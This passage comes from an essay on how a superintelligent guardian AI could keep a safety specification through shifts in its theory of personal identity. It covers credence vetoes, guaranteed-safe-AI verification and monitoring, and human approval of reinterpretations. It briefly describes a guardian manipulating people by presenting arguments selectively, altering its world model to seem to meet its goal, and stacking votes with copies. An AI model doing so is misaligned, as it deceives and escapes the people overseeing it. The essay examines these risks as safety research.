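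Bengio and colleagues rank theories by credence. They keep a theory if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the initial credence in the true theory, the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying on the list forever. For example, if the true theory starts with a credence of 10% and the designers want to be 95% sure of keeping it, α must be below 0.5%.

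The proof covers an agent that updates its beliefs on data. Animalism and the pattern view can predict all the same observations, so data alone would never change their relative credence. Only a philosophical argument could change a guardian's mind about them, and the guarantee doesn't cover that kind of change. A theory that nobody has thought of also can't be used to block an action.

Setting the floor near zero would protect animalism, but it would also admit theories under which every option is forbidden. On one strict view, a person ends whenever their consciousness stops, so everyone dies each night, and a guardian that let people sleep would be permitting a catastrophe. Preventing sleep wouldn't help, since people would eventually lose consciousness anyway.

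Bengio and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in an experiment. An agent repeatedly chose from ten options with uncertain rewards, for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. They compared several safety filters over 10,000 runs. Their cautious filter rarely rejected an option when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. A filter that averaged over theories avoided explosions when the permitted risk was small, but allowed many when it was larger.

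If the filter rejected every option, the run ended. A guardian can't avoid choosing this way, because doing nothing is also a choice. If it had to reject any policy with more than a 1% risk under any theory it still considers plausible, it would have to reject uploading because of animalism, and staying biological because both theories put that risk at 5%.

The usual reply is that the guardian should compare options instead of forbidding them. It is better to compare them by what decision theorists call regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best one available on the same theory, than by their worst cases. The largest regret is 95 points for uploading and 4.9 points for staying biological, so the guardian leaves people biological. Comparing worst cases gives the same answer if they are a total loss for uploading and a 5% loss for staying biological. But if the guardian takes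 the view about sleep seriously, every option has the same worst case and this method can't choose between them. The view about sleep doesn't affect the comparison by regret, because it ranks all the options equally.

Comparing regret across theories brings back the problem of finding a common scale. If more than about 19 times as much is at stake under the pattern view as under animalism, staying biological carries the larger regret. A pure veto avoids this problem only because it never compares the stakes under different theories.

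### Specifications that name their world model

All these methods would be easier to check if the guardian's definition stated which world model it assumed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems this way. A safety specification describes which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier uses an explicit world model to check that the AI meets the specification. The verifier might produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

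The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. For a guardian, the number could be the probability that humanity survives the next century if the guardian follows the policy. If a new world model had the same states but different probabilities, the verifier could repeat its calculation. If the new model had different states, such as "stored" alongside "alive" and "dead", somebody would have to write a new specification or a translation, and proofs about the old model would not apply to the new one. The extra work is inconvenient, but it makes the change visible, whereas de Blanc's method gave stored people a value automatically.

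Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which completely encodes everything humans might want in every context. At level 4, a specification consists of logical statements, but neural networks connect some of its human concepts, probably including "person", to physical states. Retraining the network could change who counts as a person without changing the specification's wording, so auditors would have to examine the network too.

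At the top level for world models, the system has no world model, and its specification covers every possible world. Such a specification would survive any change of theory, but it's hard to see how it could mention people. A less extreme option is to verify the system against current physics and require it to stay within conditions where that physics is known to be accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also explain how to allow for an unreliable model. If the chance that a model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof of safety over n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error each day, a proof that covers a year would justify about 69% confidence. They suggest monitoring the system for signs that its model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period, after which it would have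 to pass verification again.

Monitoring would catch a model that made bad predictions, but not one that reinterpreted "catastrophe" after adopting the many-worlds interpretation, which predicts the same observations as its main rivals. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter elsewhere, such as when a system evaluates outcomes.

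Progress since 2024 has been uneven. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would learn models simple enough to analyse formally and would correct any departures from their specifications. That would help when the environment changes, but whether an agent has departed from its specification is well defined only while the specification's terms still apply.

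Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British research agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme dropped a plan to develop specialised AI because general models had improved faster than he expected. Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went instead towards tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, which is far from specifying human survival.

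Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proof-finding. People will then have to put most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so these need the most careful auditing. The programme is also looking for a "meta-ontology", a common format in which people could express and combine many kinds of model. This could make a guardian's old and new models easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide whether "stored" in one corresponds to "alive" in the other.

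### Asking people to accept a rereading

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk limits in a specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann hopes that specifications will come close to what the people they affect would endorse on reflection. Both are discussing specifications in general, but people could deliberate on a rereading in the same way. A guardian that had come to believe the pattern view would write a new specification, in which scanned people count as survivors, but keep following the old one unless people approved the change.

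However, people would have to understand what they were approving. Few people can judge an argument about quantum mechanics or personal identity, and a superintelligent guardian might rely on arguments that nobody can follow. It could also present its arguments selectively to favor the new reading, because that reading is easier to satisfy. *Low impact agency* describes a related incentive for an agent to change its own world model so that it seems to be meeting its goal.

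But people may not need to understand the theory if they understand its consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could find cases where two specifications give different verdicts. For the pattern view, the guardian could ask whether a machine should be allowed to destroy your body if a computer then runs a copy of your mind. Most adults can understand that question, even if they don't know how to answer it.

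A separate system could also explain the proposal, so that voters wouldn't have to rely on the guardian. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories about the world and answer questions about them without having goals of its own. Its developers would still have to make sure that it had no such goals.

Asking takes time, but the delay need not be very dangerous. If the 5% risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century, waiting a year adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk. In an emergency the guardian might have only hours, so people would need to have approved a reading beforehand.

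A vote could also let a majority impose its theory. If 60% of people accepted the pattern view and the guardian then uploaded the whole population, the other 40% would regard this as mass killing. Letting people choose individually would be fairer and would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose half of humanity uploads and the risks to the two groups are independent. On the pattern view, the chance of losing both groups is 5% of 0.1%, or 0.005%. On animalism, the people who stayed biological still face a 5% risk. With 95% credence in the pattern view, the average risk of extinction is about 0.25%, compared with roughly 5% if everyone makes the same choice.

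This reduces only the risk of extinction. If animalism is true, four billion people die when they upload. The expected share of the population lost is still about 5%. A veto that applied only to extinction would allow this policy, because even if animalism is true, extinction is no more likely than if everyone stayed biological. A veto that also covered mass death would forbid it, even though all four billion had agreed to upload.

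The acceptance rule also needs a definition of "people", and that definition could change under a new theory too. If uploaded people had votes, the guardian could run a few billion copies of someone who agreed with it. Designers could prevent this by letting only those who count as people under the current definition vote on a new one. But then the software people could not vote on whether they count as people, and if the pattern view were true, the rule would exclude half of humanity.
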